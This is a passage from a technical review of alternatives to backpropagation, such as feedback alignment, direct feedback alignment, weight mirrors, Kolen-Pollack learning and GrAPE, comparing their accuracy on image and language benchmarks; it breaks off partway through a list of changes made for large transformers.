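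The general law applies to every neuron in a network that uses ReLU. It concerns the sum of the neuron's outgoing weights, each multiplied by the matching feedback weight. During training, this sum rises by exactly half the increase in the sum of the squares of the neuron's incoming weights. If the incoming weights grow, the outgoing weights must therefore move toward agreement with the feedback weights. The law does not guarantee that the incoming weights will grow, and Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that their theory does not directly explain why alignment can increase during training.

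Random feedback also rules out some solutions that fit the data, because training is unstable around them. Kunin, Nayebi and colleagues (2020) analyzed the same kind of chain in *Two Routes to Scalable Credit Assignment without Weight Symmetry*. Backpropagation is stable at every pair of weights that gives the right output, but feedback alignment is stable only where $w_1^2 + b\,w_2$ is positive. Weights of 1 and 2 would solve the example, but with a feedback weight of −1 that expression equals −1, so even a tiny disturbance would send the network away from the solution.

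### Why alignment fails in deep and convolutional networks

According to Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath (2026) in *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment*, the usual explanation for feedback alignment's poor results in convolutional networks is that convolutional layers lack flexibility. A fully connected layer usually has many weight settings that fit the data about equally well, so training can settle on one that also suits the feedback weights. A convolutional layer has much less freedom because it applies the same few weights at every position in the image.

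Depth adds to the problem because the error for a low layer passes through the random weights of every layer above it, and the mismatches compound. In *Deep Learning without Weight Transport*, Akrout, Wilson and colleagues (2019) measured the angle between these error signals and the true ones in an 18-layer and a 50-layer ResNet, a type of convolutional network with shortcuts that carry each block's input past it. The angle stayed above 80 degrees in most layers of both networks, an alignment below 0.18.

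The error signal can also have the wrong size because forward weights grow or shrink during training while the feedback weights stay fixed, as Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout (2021) point out in *Benchmarking the Accuracy and Robustness of Feedback Alignment Algorithms*. In a plain stack of 18 layers, feedback that is 20% too weak at each layer would shrink the error to 2% of its proper size. The Adam optimizer can partly correct for this because it scales each weight's steps according to the recent size of its gradients. With a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, switching from ordinary gradient descent to Adam raised feedback alignment's accuracy from 65.1% to 70.8%. Backpropagation reached 91.7% with gradient descent and 92.2% with Adam.

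Later tests on ImageNet confirmed the failure that Bartunov and colleagues had found in 2018. With ResNet-18, feedback alignment reached 2.6% accuracy in tests by Akrout and colleagues, against 69.9% for backpropagation. Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout got 14.8% against 69.6%. Xiao, Chen and colleagues got 9.5% against 66.9% in *Biologically-Plausible Learning Algorithms Can Scale to Large Datasets* (2018). Their accuracy rose to 27.0% when they sent the error through the last layer's true weights and used random weights only in the layers below. Feedback alignment did even worse with the deeper ResNet-50, reaching 1.1% against 77.1% for backpropagation.

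Boeshertz and colleagues looked for the reason that alignment stops early. They trained networks with one to four convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy fell as they added layers. In the four-layer network, the upper layers aligned with their feedback weights, but the lower ones did not. The updates also covered very few directions. To measure this, they used the effective rank of a table of numbers $M$:

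$$\text{erank}(M) = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

The $s_i$ are the table's singular values, which give the strength of each independent direction in it. Ten directions of equal strength give an effective rank of 10, while one dominant direction gives a value near 1. Over the course of training, the gradients had an effective rank of nearly 100 out of a possible 100 with backpropagation. With feedback alignment, it stayed below 20 and ended at 12. Boeshertz and colleagues call this rank collapse. Successive updates move the weights in nearly the same directions, which limits how much further the weights can align.

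They tested this explanation by changing the rank of the updates directly. Muon, a recent optimizer that gives all the directions in an update equal strength, raised feedback alignment's accuracy in the four-layer network from 59.5% to 69.5% and stopped extra layers from doing harm. Restricting each update to its two or five strongest directions made feedback alignment collapse but hurt backpropagation little. Batch normalization, which rescales activations to a standard average and spread, helped about as much as Muon. It also steadies training in other ways that the experiment did not control for, but the similar gain from Muon makes rank the more likely cause.

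The two remedies work together in larger networks too. AlexNet, in the table below, is an older convolutional network without shortcuts.

| Method | CIFAR-100, AlexNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet, AlexNet | Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment | 9.9% | 1.4% | 6.4% | 0.7% |
| With batch normalization | 31.6% | 37.1% | 28.1% | 21.6% |
| With Muon | 33.5% | 25.3% | 23.4% | 12.3% |
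| With both | 38.1% | 46.1% | 32.1% | 24.3% |
| Backpropagation | 69.9% | 71.9% | 52.6% | 40.0% |
| Backpropagation with batch normalization | 71.9% | 76.8% | 56.7% | 50.0% |

With feedback alignment, ResNet-18 did little better than guessing when it used neither remedy, and reached only about half to three fifths of backpropagation's best accuracy when it used both. Batch normalization also does not fix the problem at a larger scale, since the ResNets that failed on ImageNet already had it.

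### How closely the feedback has to match

Results improved when the feedback path had some information about the forward weights. The next table shows this for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, starting with the case where the feedback path has none. The table includes product feedback alignment, which Li and Benna (2024) introduced in *Deep Learning without Weight Symmetry*.

| Method | How the feedback path follows the forward weights | Accuracy | Backpropagation | Source |
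|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment | It does not | 9.5% | 66.9% | Xiao and colleagues |
| Sign-symmetry | Copies their signs | 62.1% | 66.9% | Xiao and colleagues |
| Sign-symmetry | Copies their signs | 64.6% | 69.7% | Li and Benna |
| Weight mirror | Estimates them from noise | 69.8% | 69.9% | Akrout and colleagues |
| Weight mirror, repeated | Estimates them from noise | 64.1% | 70.1% | Kunin and colleagues |
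| Information Alignment | Estimates them, with a limit on size | 67.9% | 70.1% | Kunin and colleagues |
| Kolen-Pollack | Makes the same changes | 70.8% | 69.9% | Akrout and colleagues |
| Symmetric Alignment | Moves toward them at every step | 69.8% | 70.1% | Kunin and colleagues |
| Product feedback alignment, random | Matches them through two tables | 68.5% | 69.7% | Li and Benna |
| Product feedback alignment, orthogonal | Matches them through two tables | 69.3% | 69.7% | Li and Benna |

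A network can therefore learn ImageNet without exact weight sharing, as long as its feedback weights stay close to the forward weights. Most of the gain comes from matching their signs. Sign-symmetry gives each feedback weight the sign of its forward counterpart and ignores the magnitude. With AlexNet, Xiao and colleagues found it slightly more accurate than backpropagation, at 52.4% against 50.9%. Moskovitz, Litwin-Kumar and Abbott (2018), in *Feedback alignment in deep convolutional networks*, also found that matching signs could be enough for competitive results. Xiao and colleagues argue that a brain could match signs more easily than it could manage full weight transport, because real neurons are either excitatory or inhibitory, so connections that start with the right signs would keep them.

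Sign-symmetry, which uses only the signs of the forward weights in the backward pass, falls further behind backpropagation on harder problems. Akrout and colleagues found that it trailed by about 8 points with ResNet-18 and 10 with ResNet-50, even in the variant that suited it best. When Robertson and Koyejo varied the number of classes from Tiny ImageNet, it trailed by 2.6 points with 10 classes and by 5.7 with 50.

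They also tried feedback weights that started as exact copies of the forward weights and stayed fixed. On 10 classes from CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy from 55.2% to 61.6%, against 75.8% for backpropagation. On 50 classes, it raised accuracy by only 1.5 points, to 34.1%, against 50.6% for backpropagation. These gaps suggest that the feedback weights have to be updated as the forward weights change.

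A weight mirror does this by sending noise through the network. Between training batches, the neurons in one layer fire at random, and their signal $x$ passes through the forward weights to give $y = Wx$. The program then changes the feedback weights by

$$\Delta B = \eta_B\, x\, y^{\top} - \lambda B$$

If the noise has mean zero, variance $s^2$ and no correlation between neurons, $x\,y^{\top}$ averages $s^2 W^{\top}$. The feedback weights therefore drift toward a multiple of the transpose, while the decay term $\lambda B$ erases their random starting values. Akrout and colleagues spent the first two epochs entirely on mirroring, then did some more mirroring after every training batch. In ResNet-50, the resulting error signals stayed within 25 degrees of the true ones in every layer, an alignment of at least 0.90, and accuracy reached 76.6%, compared with 77.1% for backpropagation.

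Kunin and colleagues could not reproduce the ResNet-18 result. They got 63.5% with the published settings, and a search over 824 settings raised this only to 64.1%. Neither the published settings nor the best ones from the search worked at all on other architectures.

"Two Routes to Scalable Credit Assignment without Weight Symmetry" traced weight mirror's instability to the size of the feedback weights. In a simplified model with one weight in each direction, the sizes stay steady only if the decay constant equals the square of the input. With more decay the weights shrink toward zero, and with less they grow exponentially. After five epochs of training ResNet-18, the feedback weights pointed in roughly the right direction, but they were orders of magnitude too large in the first layer and too small in the last. Information Alignment adds a term that limits their size. It closed most of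 the gap with backpropagation and worked better than weight mirror on deeper networks without new tuning.

Kolen-Pollack learning, which John Kolen and Jordan Pollack proposed in 1994, doesn't need noise. A forward weight $W$ and its feedback counterpart $B$ start out different but receive identical changes at every step, and both decay by the same fraction $\lambda$. The changes cancel in the difference, which leaves

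$$W(t) - B(t) = (1-\lambda)^t\,\big[W(0) - B(0)\big]$$

In the two-weight chain, a forward weight of 2 and a feedback weight of −1 start 3 apart. With a decay of 1% per step, the gap would shrink to about 1.1 after 100 steps and 0.02 after 500. Akrout and colleagues showed that the required change at each connection can be computed using only the activation at one end and the error at the other. In ResNet-50, the forward and feedback weights matched almost perfectly within 20 epochs.

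The method's lead over backpropagation on ResNet-18 is small enough to be chance, and on ResNet-50 its accuracy was 76.1%, a percentage point below backpropagation's. Kunin and colleagues used the same settings on other networks and found that the method matched backpropagation on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 but did much worse on newer variants with 50, 101 and 152 layers. They also object that a brain would have no obvious way to make exactly matching changes in two separate connections, although the method tolerated some noise in the changes.

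Symmetric Alignment did not have this trouble with depth. With settings from ResNet-18, it reached 79.2% in a 152-layer network, compared with 79.3% for backpropagation. But it reads the forward weights and gradually moves the feedback weights toward them, so it is weight transport with a delay. Even the weight-mirror and Kolen-Pollack tests involved some transport, since Akrout and colleagues passed batch normalization's scaling factors to the feedback path.

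Weight mirrors and Kolen-Pollack learning both end with nearly symmetric connections, which the brain does not appear to have. Product feedback alignment avoids this by sending the error through an extra group of neurons. A fixed random table $B$ carries the error to the extra neurons, and a second table $R$, which learns, carries it on to the layer below. Only their product has to match the forward weights:

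$$RB \approx W^{\top}$$

Each update changes $R$ by the lower layer's activation times the signal in the extra neurons. $RB$ then changes in the same way as $W^{\top}$ if $B^{\top}B$ is close to the identity, the table that leaves every signal unchanged. Li and Benna used ten extra neurons for each neuron in the layer above, because $B^{\top}B$ gets closer to the identity as a random $B$ gets taller. An orthogonal $B$ meets the condition exactly, which explains its higher score, but Li and Benna see no obvious way for a brain to build one.

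The extra neurons increase computing time and memory use. By a rough count, the feedback path of a 3 × 3 convolution has 11 times as many weights as the forward path, and training the layer takes nearly 8 times as many operations as with backpropagation.

### A narrower error signal

Hanut and Kadmon (2025), in *Training Large Neural Networks With Low-Dimensional Error Feedback*, narrowed the feedback path instead of widening it. They also split the feedback weights into two tables, $B = QP$, but $P$ compresses the error from the layer above into only $r$ numbers, and $Q$ spreads these over the neurons below. Their analysis of linear networks showed that this can fail if $P$ is random and fixed, because $P$ may discard the part of the error that matters. They therefore trained both tables, $Q$ with a rule like Kolen-Pollack's and $P$ with Oja's rule, a classical method for finding the directions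 in which a signal varies most.

On CIFAR-10, a fully connected network with four layers of 512 neurons matched backpropagation when each layer received 10 numbers, one for each class. It also needed one number per class when trained on 50, 75 or 100 classes from CIFAR-100. A convolutional network learned well with about 10 numbers in its widest layers. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, did as well as with backpropagation or slightly better.

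This seems to contradict Boeshertz and colleagues, who blamed feedback alignment's failure on updates with too few directions. But in their experiment, limiting updates to five directions barely hurt backpropagation. A few directions are probably enough if training can choose and keep adjusting them, which fixed random feedback cannot do.

Hanut and Kadmon tested only CIFAR images, and their finding may not help with language. If the feedback path must carry one number for every possible output, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need 50,000 numbers. GPT-3's layers are only 12,288 wide, so the path could not be narrower than the layers. Even a narrow path could speed up only the backward transport of errors, which takes about a third of training compute.

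### The cost of separate feedback weights

On a digital chip, the methods that recover the forward weights most accurately add computation. Kolen-Pollack learning updates a second set of weights as large as the first. Weight updates make up about a third of training compute, so this adds roughly another third. A weight mirror also updates a second set of weights, and it has to run noise through the layers as well. Akrout and colleagues used noise batches as large as their training batches, which by the same rough estimate adds about two thirds in total.

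Akrout and colleagues suggest that their methods could save time and energy on custom chips that keep forward and feedback weights in separate places. Even there, backward locking and the need to store activations would remain.

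## Direct feedback alignment on image networks

Direct feedback alignment does away with the layer-by-layer backward path. Each hidden layer receives the output error itself, multiplied by a random table of feedback weights that belongs to that layer and never changes. Nøkland (2016), in *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the method. The error signal at layer $l$ is

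$$\delta_l = (B_l\,\delta_L) \odot \sigma'(a_l)$$

where $\delta_L$ is the error at the output and $B_l$ has one row for each neuron in layer $l$ and one column for each output. The weight gradients then follow from the same formula as in backpropagation. All the hidden layers can therefore update at once when the forward pass is over, without backward locking.

Backpropagation has a similar form when all the later layers are collapsed into one table:

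$$\delta_l = (J_l^{\top}\,\delta_L) \odot \sigma'(a_l), \qquad J_l = W_L D_{L-1} W_{L-1} \cdots D_{l+1} W_{l+1}$$

Here $J_l$ is the Jacobian of the later layers, the table of rates from the section on target propagation. Each $D$ holds the slopes of one layer's nonlinear function. The weights in this product change at every training step, and the slopes change with every input. With ReLU, for example, a neuron's slope is 1 when it is active and 0 otherwise, and different images activate different neurons.

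Fixed feedback weights cannot adjust when a hidden value's effect on the output changes with the input. Suppose the layers above a hidden value $h$ compute its absolute value, which takes only two ReLU neurons. If the output is too low, $h$ should rise when it is positive and fall when it is negative. Backpropagation multiplies the error by 1 in the first case and by −1 in the second, but a fixed feedback weight has the wrong sign in one of them.

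Nøkland still got good results on small networks. The table shows test accuracies, converted from error rates. The fully connected networks have three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and use dropout, which limits overfitting by switching off random neurons during training.

| Network | Backpropagation | Feedback alignment | Direct feedback alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 57.8% | 53.1% | 57.1% |
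| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 77.5% | 72.9% | 73.1% |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-100 | 30.2% | 24.7% | 26.9% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 48.3% | 39.5% | 41.0% |

Direct feedback alignment trailed backpropagation by more on the convolutional networks, by 4 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on CIFAR-100. This may be partly due to the learning rates, which Nøkland tuned roughly for backpropagation and then used for every method. Direct feedback alignment also trained a fully connected network with 100 hidden layers to 96.1% accuracy on MNIST, while backpropagation and feedback alignment failed to converge. However, the starting weights were very simple, and Nøkland noted that backpropagation can train networks this deep with proper initialization.

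### How the weights come to match the feedback

Refinetti, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2020), in *Align, then memorise*, worked out how a fixed table can become useful. They considered a network of linear layers whose weights start at zero. Every update to the first layer is $B_1$ times something, so the layer's activations are always combinations of the columns of $B_1$. The second layer's updates multiply $B_2\,\delta_L$ by those activations, so its weights end up sandwiched between the two feedback tables. The same argument applies further up, and every layer between the first and the last has weights of the form

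$$W_l = B_l A_l B_{l-1}^{\top}$$

Here $A_l$ is a square matrix, with one row and one column per output, that accumulates from the errors during training. If every $A_l$ is close to a multiple of the identity, and the columns of each $B_l$ are orthogonal and of equal length, the feedback matrices cancel in pairs when the layers' weight matrices are multiplied together. This leaves $J_l^{\top}$ as a multiple of $B_l$, so direct feedback points in the same direction as the true gradient.

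This alignment takes away some of the freedom that the layers need to learn the task. In the small nonlinear networks that Refinetti and colleagues analyzed, the weights first aligned with the feedback weights, then gave up some of that alignment to fit the data. Among the solutions that fit well, each network reached the one closest to its feedback weights. When four-layer networks had the same feedback but different starting weights, their final weights had a cosine similarity between 0.5 and 1, compared with at most 0.01 under backpropagation.

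The method therefore works best when a network has many equally good solutions. In one example, a ReLU network had to learn a function made of two neurons, and it succeeded only if at least two of its random feedback weights were positive. If each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of this is 25% for a network with two hidden neurons and 96% for one with eight.

### Why convolutional networks fail

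The weights of a convolutional layer are much more constrained than those of a fully connected layer. A layer that applies 3 × 3 filters to a 32 × 32 image, with 64 channels going in and 64 coming out, has 36,864 weights. A table connecting every input to every output would have about 4.3 billion entries, nearly all of them zero and the rest copies of those 36,864 weights. Refinetti and colleagues pointed out that such a table cannot generally take the form that alignment requires when the feedback is random. They added that low alignment alone does not prove that a network will learn badly, since the network might reach a good solution another way.

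*Principled Training of Neural Networks with Direct Feedback Alignment* (Launay, Poli and Krzakala, 2019) had already shown that large convolutional networks learn badly with this method. Bartunov and colleagues had run out of memory when they tried it on ImageNet. For VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers, separate feedback matrices for every layer would take 55 gigabytes. Launay and colleagues made one random matrix for the largest layer and used slices of it for the smaller layers, which cut the memory needed to 13 gigabytes.

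VGG-16 then fitted in memory but hardly learned. On ImageNet it reached 0.7% accuracy, compared with 75.2% for backpropagation in the original VGG paper. On CIFAR-100 it reached 1%, the same as guessing, compared with 60% when Launay and colleagues trained it with backpropagation. The filters trained with direct feedback alignment looked random. Launay and colleagues think the respectable results of earlier, smaller networks came mostly from the final classifier, since even random filters extract some useful features from an image.

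Their measurements of alignment support this. In a network with three convolutional layers, trained on CIFAR-10, the alignment was 0.02 in the first layer, 0.15 in the second and 0.59 in the third. To test whether too little freedom to adjust the weights could explain low alignment, they froze the incoming weights of some neurons in the middle layer of a fully connected network, while letting those neurons still pass signals forward. Accuracy and alignment both rose with the number of trainable neurons up to about 100 of the layer's 800, and then leveled off.

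Weight sharing may not be the only cause, since Boeshertz and colleagues found that Muon and batch normalization helped ordinary feedback alignment in convolutional networks. It is unclear whether either would help direct feedback alignment. When Launay and colleagues added batch normalization to their three-layer convolutional network, its accuracy fell from 62.7% to 48.5% and its alignment fell to about zero in every convolutional layer.

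### Learned nonlinear feedback

Lin and colleagues put the blame on the mismatch between a fixed linear map and the deep nonlinear network that it stands in for. Their method, nonlinear direct feedback alignment, gives each hidden layer a small surrogate network that predicts the final output from that layer's activations:

$$G_l(h_l) = M_2\,\sigma(M_1 h_l)$$

The surrogate has one hidden layer, of 128 neurons in the main experiments. It trains on the correct labels with the same loss as the main network, but this loss does not change the main network's weights. The surrogate's own Jacobian then replaces the random table:

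$$\delta_l = (M_1^{\top} D\, M_2^{\top}\,\delta_L) \odot \sigma'(a_l)$$

where $D$ holds the slopes of the surrogate's 128 neurons for the current input. The feedback now changes from image to image and as training proceeds. A surrogate can do its work while the later layers are still running forward, so backward locking does not return. Its own two layers, though, learn by ordinary backpropagation.

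Lin and colleagues tested the method on full ImageNet with ResNet-32 and with ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer.

| Method | ResNet-32 | ViT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| Direct feedback alignment, 3 modules | 44.20% | 0.72% |
| Nonlinear direct feedback alignment, 3 modules | 61.28% | 66.27% |
| Backpropagation | 69.22% | 73.58% |

These are the best full-ImageNet results here with a strong baseline, but they depend heavily on block-wise backpropagation, since each network had only three modules. The last module contains the output, so it got its exact gradient, and only the other two relied on approximate feedback. Even so, the plain method lost 25 points on ResNet-32 and barely trained ViT-Tiny. A vision transformer applies the same weights to every patch of the image, much as a convolutional layer does, so a lack of freedom in its weights may have hurt it too.

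The next table shows CIFAR results for ResNet-32 with more modules. It includes forward direct feedback alignment, an earlier method that keeps a linear table for each layer but adjusts it using derivative estimates from forward passes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 4 modules | CIFAR-10, 16 modules | CIFAR-100, 4 modules | CIFAR-100, 16 modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct feedback alignment | 72.7% | 60.6% | 27.2% | 15.2% |
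| Forward direct feedback alignment | 80.6% | 77.4% | 49.1% | 48.5% |
| Nonlinear direct feedback alignment | 85.4% | 81.5% | 55.4% | 50.5% |
| Backpropagation, whole network | 92.2% | 92.2% | 68.0% | 68.0% |

When ResNet-32 was divided into 16 modules instead of 4, the nonlinear method's accuracy fell by about 4 points on CIFAR-10 and 5 on CIFAR-100, leaving it 11 and 18 points behind backpropagation. ViT-Tiny's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell much more, from 91.2% with 5 modules to 77.9% with 13, compared with 92.3% for backpropagation. The 13 modules were the 12 transformer blocks and the layer that prepares the patches. Even the finest divisions still used backpropagation within modules, because each residual block of ResNet-32 contains two convolutional layers and each transformer block contains several layers of weights. Accuracy on ImageNet would probably also fall if the networks were divided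 this finely.

Nonlinearity explains only part of the gain. Lin and colleagues also trained surrogates of the same size without the nonlinear function, which produce the same feedback for every image at any given moment. With 4 modules, these reached 81.0% on CIFAR-10 and 46.6% on CIFAR-100, about two thirds of the way from the plain method to the full one. Most of the gain therefore came from a larger feedback path that keeps learning as the network changes, and the rest came from feedback that depends on the image.

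Deeper surrogates can bring accuracy even closer to backpropagation's, but they reduce or eliminate the speed advantage that motivated the method. With two-layer surrogates, AlexNet reached 87.4% on CIFAR-10, and the backward computation took 0.92 milliseconds per batch, compared with 2.34 for backpropagation. With surrogates of up to six layers, it reached 90.5%, compared with 91.0% for backpropagation, but the time rose to 2.13 milliseconds. The first layer's surrogate was then nearly as deep as the seven layers above it. On ResNet-32, the backward computation with four-layer surrogates was slower than backpropagation's.

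These timings count only the slowest layer, as if every layer ran on its own hardware. Without parallel execution, a full training step for ResNet-32 took 46.9 milliseconds with the nonlinear method and 37.3 with backpropagation. The nonlinear method used slightly less memory, 831 megabytes compared with 880.

In *Feedback Alignment Meets Low-Rank Manifolds*, Roy, Apolinario and colleagues (2025) split each layer's weights into their independent directions and the strength of each, and built the feedback tables with the same structure. They reported accuracy comparable to backpropagation's on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. According to their conference slides, the angle between the updates and the true gradient was 40 to 45 degrees smaller than with direct feedback alignment, and transformers were left to future work. Each layer also trains on several losses of its own, which makes it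 hard to tell how much the direct feedback contributes.

### GrAPE and its calibration steps

Caillon, Fagnou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Direct Feedback Learning with Jacobian Alignment Guarantees*, kept a linear feedback table for each layer but trained it to resemble the true Jacobian. Their method is called GrAPE, for gradient-aligned projected error. During the forward pass, the program picks a random direction $p$ in a layer's activations and uses forward-mode differentiation to compute $J_l\,p$, the rate at which the outputs change along that direction. This gives an estimate of the whole Jacobian:

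$$\hat{J}_l = (J_l\,p)\,p^{\top}$$

The estimate is correct on average because $p\,p^{\top}$ averages to the identity. The program then takes one small step that raises the cosine similarity between the feedback table and the transpose of this estimate. It uses the improved table for an ordinary direct feedback update.

Caillon and colleagues proved that the estimate has a positive expected alignment with the true Jacobian, but the alignment is very small. For a layer with $n$ activations, its expected value is at most $1/\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.03 for 1,000 activations. The feedback table has to build up a useful direction from many estimates while the Jacobian keeps changing. The proof covers only the estimate, so it does not guarantee that the resulting weight updates point in a direction that reduces the loss.

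For deep networks, Caillon and colleagues therefore added calibration steps. Every $T$ epochs, the program performs one step of true backpropagation through the whole network on a randomly chosen batch. They tried $T$ = 1, 5, 10 and 50. On CIFAR-100 with batches of 256 images, calibrating every epoch means using backpropagation for about one batch in 195. The table gives results with and without a calibration step every epoch.

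| Network and test | Direct feedback alignment | The same, calibrated | GrAPE | GrAPE, calibrated | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 42.6% | 49.4% | 45.5% | 62.6% | 64.6% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 1.0% | 29.4% | 32.4% | 56.9% | 70.3% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 20.9% | 59.8% | 24.3% | 64.8% | 68.7% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 24.3% | 62.4% | 29.3% | 66.9% | 71.4% |
| ResNet-20, Tiny ImageNet | 14.2% | 46.1% | 18.6% | 49.0% | 51.7% |
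| ResNet-56, Tiny ImageNet | 15.3% | 48.4% | 20.2% | 51.7% | 56.9% |

Without calibration, GrAPE enabled VGG-16 to learn where plain direct feedback alignment had failed completely, but it improved the ResNets by only 3 to 5 points. Most of the ResNets' gain came from calibration, which raised the plain method's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by nearly 40 points. Learned feedback then added about 5 more.

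The ResNets trained for 200 epochs, so calibrating every 50 epochs allowed only about four backpropagation steps in the whole run. Surprisingly, these steps raised ResNet-56's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 24.3% to 53.9% with fixed random feedback, and from 29.3% to 56.5% with GrAPE. Caillon and colleagues suggest that larger networks need calibration because the forward-mode estimates get noisier, but that can't explain the gain for fixed random feedback, which uses no such estimates. On Tiny ImageNet, the same schedule left ResNet-56 at 24.4% with GrAPE, compared with 47.7% when calibration came every 10 epochs, so the harder task needed more frequent calibration. Caillon and colleagues used Tiny ImageNet as a proxy for full ImageNet because it takes less compute, so how GrAPE would do on full ImageNet is still unknown.

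They left forward direct feedback alignment out of their comparison because they could not reproduce its published results. For AlexNet on CIFAR-100, the original code gave 55.0% accuracy instead of the reported 57.3%, and their own version gave 33.6%. Lin and colleagues later got 60.7% with the method, against 61.3% for backpropagation, so comparing these repairs across papers is not very reliable.

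In the main experiments, which ran the layers one after another, each training step took 6 to 20% longer with GrAPE than with backpropagation. A prototype that ran the layer updates in parallel took 12.1 milliseconds per batch on a small transformer with eight layers and a width of 128, compared with 35.8 for backpropagation. This threefold speedup is unlikely to carry over to large networks, since Caillon and colleagues estimate an optimistic limit of 1.3 to 1.7 times from their count of operations. A network that small probably leaves much of the chip idle, which gives parallel execution an unusual advantage.

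They also trained a standard-size transformer for 20 epochs on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. When the error went directly to each transformer block, with ordinary backpropagation inside the block, perplexity was 52.0 with fixed random feedback and 42.3 with GrAPE, compared with 29.8 for backpropagation. Calibrating GrAPE every epoch lowered its perplexity to 33.1, but calibrating every 10 epochs lowered it only to 40.4. Results were much worse when the error went separately to the layers inside each block, with GrAPE reaching 81.1 without calibration and 67.3 with calibration every epoch, even though the attention layers still used backpropagation internally.

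## Direct feedback alignment on transformers and language

Caillon and colleagues tested GrAPE on a transformer from *Direct Feedback Alignment Scales to Modern Deep Learning Tasks and Architectures* (Launay, Poli and colleagues, 2020), the broadest attempt to show that direct feedback alignment works on modern networks. Launay, Poli and colleagues tried the method on eight tasks with eleven network designs. They argued that image recognition should not be the only test of a training method. Direct feedback alignment had failed on convolutional layers, but many networks have none. The method nearly matched backpropagation on some tasks but fell well short on language.

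### From near-parity to a clear gap

The table gives some of their results. The last column is for networks in which only the top layer was trained, while the layers below kept their random starting weights. Higher is better for every measure except perplexity.

| Task | Network | Measure | Backpropagation | Direct feedback alignment | Top layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting clicks | DeepFM | AUC | 0.7954 | 0.7956 | 0.7920 |
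| Predicting clicks | AFN | AUC | 0.7933 | 0.7924 | 0.7859 |
| Predicting clicks | Deep & Cross | AUC | 0.8104 | 0.8009 | 0.7324 |
| Classifying papers (Cora) | GraphConv | Accuracy | 80.1% | 79.9% | 37.0% |
| Classifying papers (PubMed) | DNAConv | Accuracy | 87.2% | 79.9% | 42.2% |
| Rendering synthetic scenes | NeRF | PSNR | 31.0 | 25.4 | – |
| Rendering real scenes | NeRF | PSNR | 26.5 | 20.8 | – |
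| Predicting text, feedback per block | Transformer | Perplexity | 29.8 | 52.0 | 428 |
| Predicting text, feedback per sub-layer | Transformer | Perplexity | 29.8 | 93.3 | 428 |

The click-prediction networks are recommender systems, which estimate whether a user will click on an item. AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random clicked item above a random unclicked one, and differences of 0.001 matter in this field. Direct feedback alignment scored within 0.001 of backpropagation on DeepFM and AFN. However, a simple model without deep layers already scored 0.7915, so a deep network could add little. The deep layers mattered most in Deep & Cross, where direct feedback alignment trailed backpropagation by nearly 0.01.

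The graph networks classify scientific papers using their content and the citations between them. The hidden layers clearly learned, since accuracy on Cora was more than double what it was with only the top layer trained. But every design except DNAConv has only two layers. With a single hidden layer, direct feedback alignment is the same as ordinary feedback alignment, and the random table replaces only one layer of weights. DNAConv has five attention layers in a row, which let each paper draw more on some of its neighbors than on others. It trailed backpropagation by 2 to 3 points on two of the datasets and by 7 on PubMed.

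Launay and colleagues suggested that DNAConv needed more tuning, since its alignment with the true gradient on Cora was 0.92, the highest of the five designs. ChebConv had the second-highest alignment, 0.87, but also the second-largest average gap in accuracy, so high alignment in one layer evidently doesn't guarantee a good final result.

NeRF (neural radiance fields) is a harder test of depth. A network with ten fully connected layers learns a three-dimensional scene from photographs, then predicts the color and opacity of any point from any angle. PSNR measures, in decibels, how closely the rendered picture matches the real one. Direct feedback alignment scored about 5.6 decibels lower than backpropagation, so its squared error was nearly four times as large. Its pictures had the right geometry but were blurrier, with stray pixels that did not appear with backpropagation. Launay and colleagues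 suspected that the noise arose because training pulls the weights toward the random feedback. They tuned only the learning rate, so more tuning might have helped. Still, the method's failures are usually blamed on convolutional layers, and this network has none.

### The first transformer results

For language, Launay and colleagues trained a small transformer on WikiText-103, which has more than 100 million tokens. The model had six blocks, a width of 512 and a context of 128 tokens. Each block has an attention sub-layer, which passes information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feedforward sub-layer, which processes each token separately.

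They sent the random feedback in the same two ways that Caillon and colleagues later used. Sending it to each block gave a perplexity of 52.0 after 20 epochs, compared with 29.8 for backpropagation. Sending it to each sub-layer raised perplexity to 93.3. Even the sub-layer version used backpropagation inside attention and from the first block to the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into numbers.

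The network was learning, since training the top layer alone left perplexity at 428, though with less suitable optimizer settings. When direct feedback alignment used the usual optimizer settings for transformers, its perplexity was 95.0 per block and 182 per sub-layer. Most of the improvement over these results came from dropping the standard learning-rate schedule and making the Adam optimizer average its gradient sizes over more steps. The second change also lowered backpropagation's perplexity from 34.4 to 29.8.

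Launay and colleagues took this as a sign that intensive tuning could close the gap. A reviewer for the NeurIPS 2020 conference asked them to acknowledge the weaker language results in the abstract. The published abstract mentions a larger gap for transformers and attributes it to a need to rethink common practices for large networks.

### A scaling law for direct feedback

Filipovich, Launay and colleagues, all at the French company LightOn, then tested that hope on larger models. They trained transformers with 57 million to 509 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of English web text. LightOn had built an optical processor that could compute the random feedback, so the company stood to gain from a positive result. The models had the same general design as GPT-3 but read only 512 tokens at a time. The researchers tuned the optimizer settings separately for each method and run.

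They also made four changes to help direct feedback alignment:

- They took the error just below the output layer, which shortened it from 51,200 numbers (one for each token in the vocabulary) to between 576 and 1,408. This saved memory and slightly improved the loss, but it means that the error had already passed backward through the true weights of the output layer.
- They sent the random feedback to the top of each block and used backpropagation inside the block, which improved the loss significantly.
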